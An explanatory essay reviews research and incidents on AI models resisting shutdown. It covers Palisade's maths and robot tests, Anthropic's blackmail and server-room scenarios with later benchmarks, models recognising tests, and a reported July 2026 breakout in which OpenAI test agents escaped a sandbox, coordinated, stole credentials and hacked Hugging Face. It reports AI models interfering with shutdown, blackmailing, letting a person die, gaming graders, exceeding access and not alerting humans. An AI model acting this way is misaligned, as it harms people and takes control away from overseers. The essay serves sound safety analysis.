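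Agents still depend on a host. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), an analysis of agents that pay their own running costs, points out that shutting down the machine or account an agent runs on can disable it, even if it has plenty of money. The company that runs a model can also still cut off a user, as OpenAI could have done with ChaosGPT. It can't do so when people run the model on their own hardware, as Masumori and colleagues did with one of their six agents, though the owner can still switch off the machine. An agent also still can't black out a city unless someone connects it to the grid's controls or it breaks into them.

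Refusal is a less consistent safeguard. In the 1,000 test cases, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b declined to choose 99.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 68%, but 13 of the 20 models refused in fewer than 1% of cases. Declining to answer a test question is also different from turning down a goal. Safety training can easily lead a model to refuse "destroy humanity", but an order to keep running sounds like routine maintenance. Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted the goal of surviving in Mohammadi and Yavari's game and refused only to take power from the hospitals. The OpenLife software's instruction against self-preservation was a line of text that anyone running the software can delete.

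## Experiments in which models were told to allow shutdown

An agent told to survive is following its instructions when it resists shutdown. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, tested the opposite case. It gave language models easy maths problems, announced partway through that the computer was about to shut down, and in many versions of the test told them to allow the shutdown. Some models interfered with it anyway.

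### The maths test

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, including some from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Each model worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it could run commands, including one that fetched the next maths problem. After a few problems, a message warned the model that its next request would trigger a shutdown.

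To comply, the model only had to ask for the next problem as before, and the machine would shut down before the set was finished. Schlatter and colleagues counted a run as resistance if the model interfered with the shutdown mechanism and so answered further problems. Failed attempts didn't count, so the rates may understate how often models tried to resist.

The shutdown mechanism was software in the same sandbox as the maths problems, where the model could reach it with the tools it was using for its task. This placement suited the experiment because the researchers wanted to know whether a model would use such access, but the off switch of a dangerous system should not be put there.

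### Wording and placement

ScienceAlert reported that eight of the thirteen models interfered with the shutdown at least once in 1,000 runs when they were given no instruction about it. Thorstad gives rates of 88% to 95% for the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. He doesn't find this surprising, since the models had a job to do and no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

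Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 interfered with shutdown only when the researchers explicitly told them to avoid it. A record of allowing shutdown in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave when ordered to keep running.

When the user's message asked the model to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5. Grok 4 responded much less to the same request, and its rate depended heavily on the wording:

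| Instruction to Grok 4 | Runs with interference |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| Allow the shutdown | 72% |
| Allow it even if the task is unfinished | 67% |
| Allow it, with priority over "literally any other instruction" | 2% |
| Allow the shutdown, with the request in the system prompt | 97% |

The last figure is the highest rate of resistance that Schlatter and colleagues found despite an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. Its 95% confidence interval is narrow, at 96% to 98%, because there were so many runs. The interval reflects only chance variation within this test, not how often the same model would resist in a different job.

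Models were consistently less likely to obey the request to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt. The system prompt holds a company's standing instructions, and developers train models to give it more weight than a user's message. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish's *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (2025), an earlier report based on about 100 runs per condition, had found the same effect in OpenAI's models and offered no explanation. This result may be the most troubling one for anyone running an agent, because a company that wanted its agent always to accept shutdown would naturally put that rule in the system prompt.

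### Were the instructions unclear?

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* argues that the models were confused about their priorities because they had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, without a clear statement of which came first. The researchers rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and used a stricter measure, which counted the model as complying only if its next action was to request another problem.

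With no advance instruction about shutdown, Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. In many of the other runs, it tried to submit its answers early or save its work rather than sabotage the shutdown. Asking it to allow the shutdown raised compliance to 84%. Compliance reached 100% when the researchers told the model that the shutdown took precedence over all other instructions and that it should keep requesting problems after the warning. The same wording also ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, over 500 runs each.

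Gemini's written reasoning fits this explanation. In 89% of the runs where it was asked to allow the shutdown but didn't comply at once, it wrote that the shutdown notice might be part of the real challenge. The researchers compare this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. Most players would assume that the puzzle is to get the key without ending the game.

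One commenter on their post thought the original request was clear enough. If a teacher setting a maths quiz told students to let go of their pen if someone came to take it, a student who hid the pen could hardly claim the instruction was ambiguous. I agree that the wording was clear, but a model that has spent much of its training on artificial puzzles may well treat an odd announcement as another puzzle.

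A participant in a one-week project sprint at Bluedot, an AI safety training organisation, tested o4-mini with both sets of instructions. Palisade's instructions asked the model to allow shutdown even if the task was unfinished. With these, o4-mini interfered with shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's much larger sample. It never interfered when given instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's.

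Palisade had also tested stricter wording, which usually reduced resistance without ending it. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Palisade concluded that neither ambiguity nor survival behaviour could be "the whole explanation". Google DeepMind ran Palisade's wording in its own version of the test and confirmed that it worked less well than Google DeepMind's wording. One difference may be that Google DeepMind's instructions also told the model how to comply.

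I think ambiguity explains much of the resistance, but it doesn't explain the system prompt result. The same request should be at least as clear in the system prompt, and carry more authority.

Perfect compliance in a test is also limited evidence of safety. If a model never fails in 1,000 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. With only 100 runs, it could be as high as about 3 in 100. In Palisade's first report, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time it was told to allow shutdown. In the later, larger study, it sometimes interfered despite such an instruction, although the researchers had also changed the set-up.

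Google DeepMind doesn't claim that its wording would work in other settings. It describes the original finding as evidence of accident risk, meaning harm that unclear instructions cause without the user or the model intending it. Palisade replied, as quoted in Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, that "in the real world, AI models will often face conflicting instructions". These positions are closer than the argument about survival makes them sound. Google DeepMind read through the model's mistakes before finding wording that worked, but an electricity company writing instructions for a grid agent would have to set the order of priorities before it knew what would go wrong.

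### Survival or the task?

One result in Palisade's first report looked like self-preservation. When the researchers told the models that the computer hosted the only copy of them and that they would never run again after a shutdown, resistance rose substantially in every model tested. The researchers warned against reading much into this, because the message was so unrealistic that the models had probably recognised the situation as fictional.

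A reader who commented on that report found that the effect nearly disappeared when finishing the problems was no longer the goal. The reader rewrote the instructions as a scoring system that gave the model points for answers until a shutdown notice arrived, and after that only for shutting down. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown, and codex-mini, an OpenAI coding model, did so once. When the reader added a line much like Palisade's warning that the model would never run again, o4-mini avoided shutdown twice in 100 runs and the other two models never did. The reader had refined the instructions by trying them on o4-mini and codex-mini, so the results for o3 are the fairest test.

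In a similar test, Google DeepMind told Gemini that the shutdown would wipe it and that a newer model would replace it, but kept the clear statement that shutdown took priority. Gemini still complied in all 1,000 runs.

The researchers also used the original, less explicit instructions in a version where the shutdown request arrived only after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini complied every time. A model that valued its own continued existence would have had the same reason to resist after the last problem as before it, so this is good evidence that the unfinished work mattered more than survival in this test.

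The models' own explanations also suggest that they interfered to complete their tasks, though these explanations are poor evidence. When Palisade asked models what they had done, they often admitted to the interference and gave this reason. But in one case a model reported that it had followed an instruction to override the shutdown, when it had been told to allow it.

Even if no model has a lasting drive to survive, the instrumental argument still applies. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that a model can conclude anew in each task that staying on would help, and that an instruction about shutdown won't rule out other unwanted actions that might also help. Another commenter replied that if operators can set limits in plain language that reliably override the task, they have a powerful and dangerous tool but not an agent with aims of its own. That is reassuring only if the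 limits are reliable, and Grok 4 disobeyed the instruction to allow shutdown most often when it was given in the system prompt, where operators normally set limits.

### A shutdown button for a robot

In February 2026 Palisade Research repeated the experiment with a physical machine. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a robot dog controlled by a language model, which saw through the dog's camera and had the task of patrolling a room. The room contained a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". If someone pressed it, the robot would shut down at its next action.

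The model saw a person press the button and acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and in 52 of 100 simulated ones. Ten trials are too few to show whether the physical setting made any difference. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown made resistance less common in the simulation but didn't eliminate it.

To someone in the room, the button looked just like an independent stop, but it worked through software that the model could reach.

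### Newer models

All thirteen models in Palisade's main study date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released several generations of successors. In *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Kahn (2026) reports on experiments at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz with seven later models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in about 1% of runs when it was alone, but in 31% when the scenario included another AI model.

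The same models also protected each other. In these scenarios, a model had to assess another model's work or manage its files, and doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model it had previously worked well with, though nobody had asked it to.

This result counts against the view that models resist shutdown only to finish their tasks, because here preventing shutdown meant doing the task badly or not at all. Dawn Song, the computer scientist who led the research, told Kahn that her team didn't know why it happened. The team's possible explanations include that the models were imitating patterns in their training data or applying the idea of avoiding harm too broadly.

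Kahn also describes research that Google DeepMind published in March 2026, which suggested that most earlier cases of scheming to avoid shutdown came from prompts that stressed how important it was to achieve the goal. Without such language, the rate of scheming dropped to almost zero. Song said that her team's prompts contained no such language.

The most recent failure rates come from *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), which inserted verifiable stop requests into records of coding work and recorded how seven models responded. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to stop in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% on any set. Qwen 3.8 27B, a model that anyone can download, reached 11.7% on one.

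Grok 4.6's results of 0.4% or less in *ShutdownMod* aren't comparable with the 97% that Palisade recorded for Grok 4. *ShutdownMod* records only how a model responds to a stop request and gives it no shutdown mechanism to interfere with, so a model could do well on this test and still do badly on Palisade's.

Models again often gave unfinished work as a reason for carrying on. In 12% to 26% of the failures, depending on the set of tasks, the model wrote that the task took priority. In others, it wrote that the task was nearly done. One stop request included a notice that the agent had used 95% of its budget. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, treated this as a deadline and wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

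Doubt about who had sent the request was another frequent reason. But in sessions recorded from real developers' work, 61% of the failures came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine.

Being able to verify a stop request still made a large difference. In a smaller set of runs without that ability, Fable 5's failure rate on one set of tasks rose from 0% to 23%, and Qwen's from 11.7% to 47.5%. Ignoring an unverified stop request can be sensible, because otherwise anyone able to add a sentence to a file could halt the agent. When the researchers hid fake stop orders in the data that agents were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen none. An agent that controls a critical system would need to obey real stop orders and ignore fake ones, since stopping a grid controller with a forged message could itself cause a blackout.

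### A job with no end

Palisade thinks the resistance most likely comes from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries solutions to problems and is rewarded for those that work. A model can earn rewards by getting round obstacles to the answer. Petr Lebedev, a spokesman for Palisade, told ScienceAlert that to such a model a shutdown "just reads like another obstacle". In *All Compute Is Food*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Palisade's director Jeffrey Ladish, who co-wrote the study, likewise attributes the behaviour to a strong drive to complete tasks. Palisade says more work is needed to confirm this explanation.

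Thorstad is right that these experiments don't show what a model would do if resisting shutdown could kill people. The maths test involved no significant harm, and seven of the thirteen models never interfered when asked to allow the shutdown. The experiments better support the narrower claim in *The Law of Stop* (2026), an analysis of how law should govern AI agents, that "instructions alone do not secure compliance with a stop command".

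Developers need to know why a model resists shutdown, because the remedy for a habit of finishing tasks may not work on a drive to survive. The motive matters much less to an engineer whose agent is damaging the grid, because the engineer needs the agent to stop mid-task, which is when a habit of finishing does the most harm.

The models shut down without resistance after the last maths problem. Balancing a power grid is a task that never ends, so an agent that resisted shutdown while it had work left could keep resisting for as long as it ran, even if nobody had told it to survive.

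## A simulated choice between being replaced and saving a life

In Palisade's trials, a model that resisted shutdown hurt nobody. But in *Agentic Misalignment*, a study Anthropic published in June 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues placed models in a fictional company and, in one version, gave them control of an alarm on which a man's life depended. That version met all three Skynet conditions, though with only one life at risk: the model had a goal that replacement would defeat, it controlled a safety system, and it could cancel a call for help before anyone stepped in.

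### The man in the server room

The study covered 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes how a run unfolded. The instructions described the model as a company's autonomous email agent. In some versions they also gave it a harmless goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The company emails it read showed that an executive called Kyle planned to deactivate the model and install a different AI.

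Kyle then became trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, which triggered an automated call to the emergency services. The call had to pass through the model and would save Kyle unless the model cancelled it. The model could cancel alerts that it classed as unimportant, a power intended for drills, according to VentureBeat.

On average, the models cancelled the alert about 60% of the time. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, did so in 65% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 94%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. In one run, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that stopping the alert was severe but that it "guarantees the executive cannot execute the wipe".

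In the better-known version of the test, Kyle again planned to replace the model, but this time another email revealed that he was having an affair, which the model could use to blackmail him. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat* gives a much lower rate of 12% for Meta's Llama 4. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest blackmail rate of Fortune's five models but cancelled the alert more often than any other model in the study.

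### Which pressures mattered

The researchers also ran the blackmail and leaking scenarios with no threat to the model and no conflict over goals. No model blackmailed anyone, and only Llama 4 Maverick leaked confidential information, in one run out of a hundred. The models therefore weren't blackmailing or leaking at random.

The threat of replacement alone was enough to produce misconduct. In some versions, the model had no assigned goal and learned that its replacement would be more capable and have the same goals. This should have removed most of the instrumental reason to resist, because the replacement would carry on the same work. Salib still reports high rates of misconduct. In one such run, Claude Opus 4 wrote that it couldn't verify the claim about the new system's priorities, and added, "If the wipe proceeds, I lose all ability to advance my mandate."

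Models also leaked confidential plans when they faced a conflict of goals but no threat. In this test, the company changed direction in a way that clashed with the model's assigned goal, and an apparent competitor asked for the plans. The scenario made clear that the model wouldn't be replaced for refusing and that leaking wouldn't improve its position. All 16 models leaked in some runs, from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 99% or 100% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models. An agent with no interest in its own survival could therefore still act against its operators.

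Telling the models "do not jeopardize human safety" reduced the misconduct but didn't stop it, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says*.

The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real before acting. According to Lynch's summary, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Claude blackmailed 55% of the time when it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% when it concluded that it was a test. The model sorted the runs itself, so whatever led it to one conclusion might also have affected its behaviour. Both rates are well below 96%, so thinking about the question may have made the model more careful. But the gap between the two rates is large enough to cast doubt on good results from any model that recognises a test.

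### A contrived choice

Anthropic called the server-room scenario "extremely contrived". For the blackmail scenario, Lynch described trying hundreds of prompts to get Claude to blackmail anyone. The team made the chief executive unreachable, had other employees try and fail to change Kyle's mind, and set an imminent deadline. Lynch wrote that all of this was needed to make harm look like the only choice left. The percentages come from a deliberate search for bad behaviour, so they don't estimate how often a deployed agent would do the same.

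The models could always choose the harmless option of accepting replacement, but the researchers removed any harmless way of avoiding it. Salib expects this kind of choice to be common in practice because companies regularly replace old models with new ones. They do, but a model being replaced rarely has a chance to let the person who ordered the replacement die.

The models may also have been role-playing. The researchers listed a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect among the study's limitations, after the principle that a gun shown early in a play should go off before the end. A model given a handful of emails containing an affair, a deadline and a threat may continue the story they suggest.

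Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, dismissed the research as unserious for reasons like these, then rewrote the blackmail scenario to resemble an ordinary change of software supplier. According to Zvi, Claude Opus 4 still often schemed to avoid replacement, which Nostalgebraist found more alarming than the original results. The scheming seemed to depend largely on one line in the system prompt about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. Lynch replied that the behaviour persisted in the study without that line. Both findings can be right, since they come from different versions of the scenario.

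Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, defended the study by arguing that a model shouldn't blackmail people even in an unrealistic situation. This seems right for a model that controls real equipment, because if it cancels a real alert after deciding that the emails seem fictional, the ambulance still doesn't come.

Lynch said nobody had seen this behaviour in real use because agents had limited permissions. Many could read emails but not send them, needed a person to approve their actions, or worked in a sandbox. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that developers are now giving agents more tools and more permission to make decisions without human input.

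### The same tests in 2026

A later project, *From 8B to Frontier*, ran the scenarios on 22 models, including several released in 2026. It tested ten of them on the server-room scenario, with 100 runs for each set of instructions. These are some of the results without any added safety instruction:

| Model | Cancelled the alert | Blackmailed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91% | 99% |
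| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's newer models did much better, while other recent models were as bad as those of 2025 or worse. A model's blackmail rate was also a poor guide to how it would handle the alert, so it would be little help in choosing a model to run an alarm system. Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, blackmailed in about a quarter of runs but let Kyle die in most of them, while Kimi K2.6 did almost the reverse.

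Adding "do not jeopardize human safety" to the instructions reduced how often DeepSeek V4 Pro cancelled the alert from 91% to between 10% and 13%. That is a large improvement, but the model would still be unfit to control a real alarm, and an operator might forget to include the instruction.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the alert alone and, in all 100 runs, also sent urgent emails telling the available contacts about the emergency and where Kyle was. GPT-5.5 considered exploiting the emergency in 68% of its responses but never did.

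### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. In a longer technical account with the same title, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the original failures mainly to a gap in safety training. Almost all of that training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. When Claude 4 models worked as agents, they fell back on patterns from the text they were first trained on, which Kutasov and colleagues think included science fiction about AI.

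Training Claude on examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in very similar scenarios only reduced its average rate of misconduct from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The rate fell to about 3% when the example answers also included the ethical reasons for refusing, and to about 1% with a larger set of such examples.

Another set of examples worked just as well with a small fraction of the data. In these, a user asked for advice on an ethical dilemma, and Claude gave a thoughtful answer. Claude was in no danger and had no tools to misuse, so the examples looked very little like the test. This makes the improvement more convincing, because the model can't have learned it by memorising the right answer to the test.

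Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how it wants Claude to behave, and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding unneeded tool descriptions to ordinary safety exercises brought a smaller improvement.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on look-alike scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike those scenarios it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues accept that Opus 4.5's score of zero doesn't guarantee safety in every situation, and that they can't rule out scenarios in which it would take catastrophic action on its own.

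### Did the models recognise the test?

One reader of *From 8B to Frontier* suspected that the newest models scored so well because they knew they were being tested. In at least one response, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had correctly identified the blackmail scenario as a test. The project's author agreed that more realistic instructions would be worth trying.

Anthropic investigated this directly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had taken deceptive actions only twice in about 52,000 test prompts. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which describes Anthropic's tests before release, reports an experiment on 100 invented scenarios much like those used in training. In more than 80% of them, the model said that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved in any. Researchers then found patterns of activity inside the model linked to fiction, fakery and testing, and suppressed them one at a time while the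 model worked.

Suppressing some of these patterns had no effect on misconduct. Suppressing others raised it, usually to 1–5% and at most to 8% or 9%. When the researchers suppressed randomly chosen patterns, the model never misbehaved, so disruption alone can't explain the increase. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without any interference. In these scenarios, the newer model's recognition of the test could account for much of its improvement over Sonnet 4.

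The results were more encouraging on other tests. In scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression raised Sonnet 4.5's rate of misconduct only to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In scenarios about framing someone for financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests explains some but not all of the model's good behaviour.

Anthropic tried to make Claude Opus 4.5 less likely to suspect it was being tested by removing some of the training that might have encouraged this. The model voiced that suspicion about as often as Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed the patterns linked to the suspicion, though, Opus 4.5's blackmail rate rose only slightly. The Opus 4.5 *System Card* (2025) reports that Anthropic no longer treats these scenarios as its main evidence on this kind of misconduct, because models recognise them so often.

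The perfect score for Claude Haiku 4.5 needs particular caution. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes the model's system card, in which Anthropic declined to publish full results for the blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. Because the model often said it was being tested, Anthropic didn't trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

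Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave well. *Propensity Inference* (2026) describes a scenario in which Haiku 4.5 received emails about its replacement and an alert accusing it of copying itself elsewhere. The model correctly concluded that this was a test and refused to take part. The researchers still counted the run as a failure because the model hadn't reported the security incident to a person.

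Fixing a model's behavior in one scenario also doesn't show how it will behave in others. In their summer 2026 follow-up, Lynch and colleagues credit Anthropic with substantial progress on the original blackmail tests but report new failures in other simulations, including agents that secretly changed code or helped users commit fraud. They warn that a low failure rate may only mean that researchers haven't yet found the version of a scenario that the model handles badly.

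## The July 2026 breakout from OpenAI's test environment

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for researchers to share. On 21 July, the day before "Skynet Day", OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. The break-in had ended more than a week earlier.

Three accounts cover most of what happened. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) first, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI published a technical report in August. The third account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what three researchers found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety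 organisation.

### A test that some agents couldn't pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, an 898-task test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Under the instructions, no other method would count.

Some tasks are impossible because the weakness can't be used to reach the flag. The test's designers didn't intend this, but such tasks are hard to identify in advance, and the designers estimate that they make up 30% to 40% of the total. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks.

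OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes with no direct internet connection and meant each agent to work alone. However, all the agents had access to a shared service that supplied standard software packages, and they got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in it.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had turned off its filters against hacking so that the test would measure its full ability.

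### From one note to a message board

The first message dates from 12 May, two months before the break-in. An agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it left a note in the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents came across notes like this and added their own. OpenAI had given them all the same login, so they could do this without breaking into anything. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly using what they had learned from one another's notes.

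A month later, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service. Their traffic crashed it late on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it, which erased the message board. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight and had a new message board by the following afternoon.

One agent wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents assigned one another work, set up personal mailboxes and invited vetoes before taking risky steps. One agent passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newcomer later coordinated hundreds of other agents.

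### Trying to fool a check that didn't exist

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, because OpenAI did not check how the agents had obtained them. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would examine the record of their work and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They spent the next few days trying to fool the check they expected.

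The agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier test runs or clues about the scoring. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' login credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, an agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal some of the company's credentials. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on a server, and in less than 13 hours the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. About 700 agents took part in the attack. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories and some internal data.

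OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to steal, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. The two motives overlapped. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other runs.

Those counts come from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to it because there were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They didn't have time to check the counts in detail, and they couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from their report, though they say any removal that matters to their conclusions is disclosed in the text.

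At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped simultaneously. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that an outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

### What people noticed, and when

The agents attacked with their safeguards turned off. Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring and disclosed it on 16 July. To reconstruct the attack, its staff first tried commercial AI models, but those models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. This slowed the investigation, and the staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, which they used to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events.

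OpenAI had several earlier chances to discover what its agents were doing:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using the message board, and agents had reached the internet | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | Agents were scanning the internal network | Traced the activity to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 5 July | Someone had gained administrator control of the package service | Rebuilt the service and resumed testing two days later |
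| 17 July | Hugging Face had reported a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Accounts linked to the package service were behaving oddly | Began stopping the test runs five and a half hours later |

The responders on 27 June had already identified the message board and the use of the package service to reach other parts of the network. They had most of the facts they needed but didn't think these justified stopping a test. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't understand in early July why the message board mattered.

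The final alert was unrelated to Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control of the package service. Between the alert at 12:03 UTC and 17:37, when responders began stopping the runs, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. They also created a new administrator account. Three minutes before responders stepped in, one agent solved the challenge OpenAI had set it.

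OpenAI discovered the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. It announced its agents' involvement the next day.

### Why the agents did it

OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training that had rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and earned the reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent took administrator control of its machine and changed the time, which also earned a reward. OpenAI's later review found that cheating and attempts to go outside permitted bounds had both become more common during the research model's training.

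The agents' persistence made this worse. Unsolved tasks made up only 22% of the test (198 tasks), but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. The sandbox became an obstacle to finishing the tasks, much as the shutdown may have been in Palisade's maths test.

Agents also took on goals from one another. OpenAI had trained its models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool, and some had learned during training to improvise when it was missing. On the message board, agents accepted assignments from agents they had no connection with. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the scope of its task, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

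The fourth cause was missing safeguards. OpenAI's products have standing instructions to stay within bounds, filters that block hacking, and an optional second model that reviews risky actions, but the test had none of these. When OpenAI later ran the models with the standing instructions and software from its products, their tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some experiments.

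That is a large improvement, but it might not be enough when so many agents run at once. Reducing 700 attackers by a factor of 100 would still leave about seven, and a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the rest.

OpenAI's own timeline makes it hard to accept the company's claim that the incident was an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May, in training runs unrelated to hacking, and rebuilding the package service kept them off the internet for less than two days.

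### Agents that held back

The board had 533 agents on it well before the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined in. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused outright, after reasoning that another agent's uploads to Hugging Face were malicious and that it should avoid them.

Other agents went further but still ruled out some actions. One had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's servers and decided on ethical grounds not to use it for either, but it kept using stolen credentials. Another considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset and asked the board for consent. It dropped the idea after a fellow agent vetoed it because it would mean manipulating a person.

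These agents understood their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Yet none of them alerted a human, and the investigators found at most six that considered it. One of the six decided there was no user to notify. An obvious way to report problems might have helped in that case, though none of the agents looked for one.

### The breakout and the three conditions

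Nobody had told these agents to survive, and their behaviour doesn't look like self-preservation. Many risked ending their own runs to help the group. For example, some tried to crash the program they were supposed to attack, to see whether the system would replace it with an easier version. If the experiment failed, the agent running it would almost certainly fail its task. One agent received permission on the condition that it accept "permadeath", and it agreed.

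Many of the agents that volunteered had already seen a calculated flag and assumed that this disqualified them. "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," one wrote. This reasoning fits a goal of beating the test better than a goal of staying running. But stopping one agent achieved little, because its notes, tools and stolen keys remained available to the others. The agents that broke into OpenAI's systems on 19 July relied on material left by agents from the week before.

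Hugging Face's servers were not a critical system in the sense used here, since nobody's life depended on them. The company found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets. But the agents had enough control to change how some of its machines ran, and one agent's decision not to use a key helped prevent worse damage.

In the films, people give Skynet control of the missiles. OpenAI's agents had permission to install software packages and attack a practice target, and they gained the rest of their access themselves. An operator who lists what an agent can reach therefore also has to consider what it could break into from there. The agents' success against Hugging Face doesn't prove that they could take over a power grid, which may not be connected to the internet. But OpenAI says their methods worked against "hardened production environments", meaning live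 systems that had been secured against attack.

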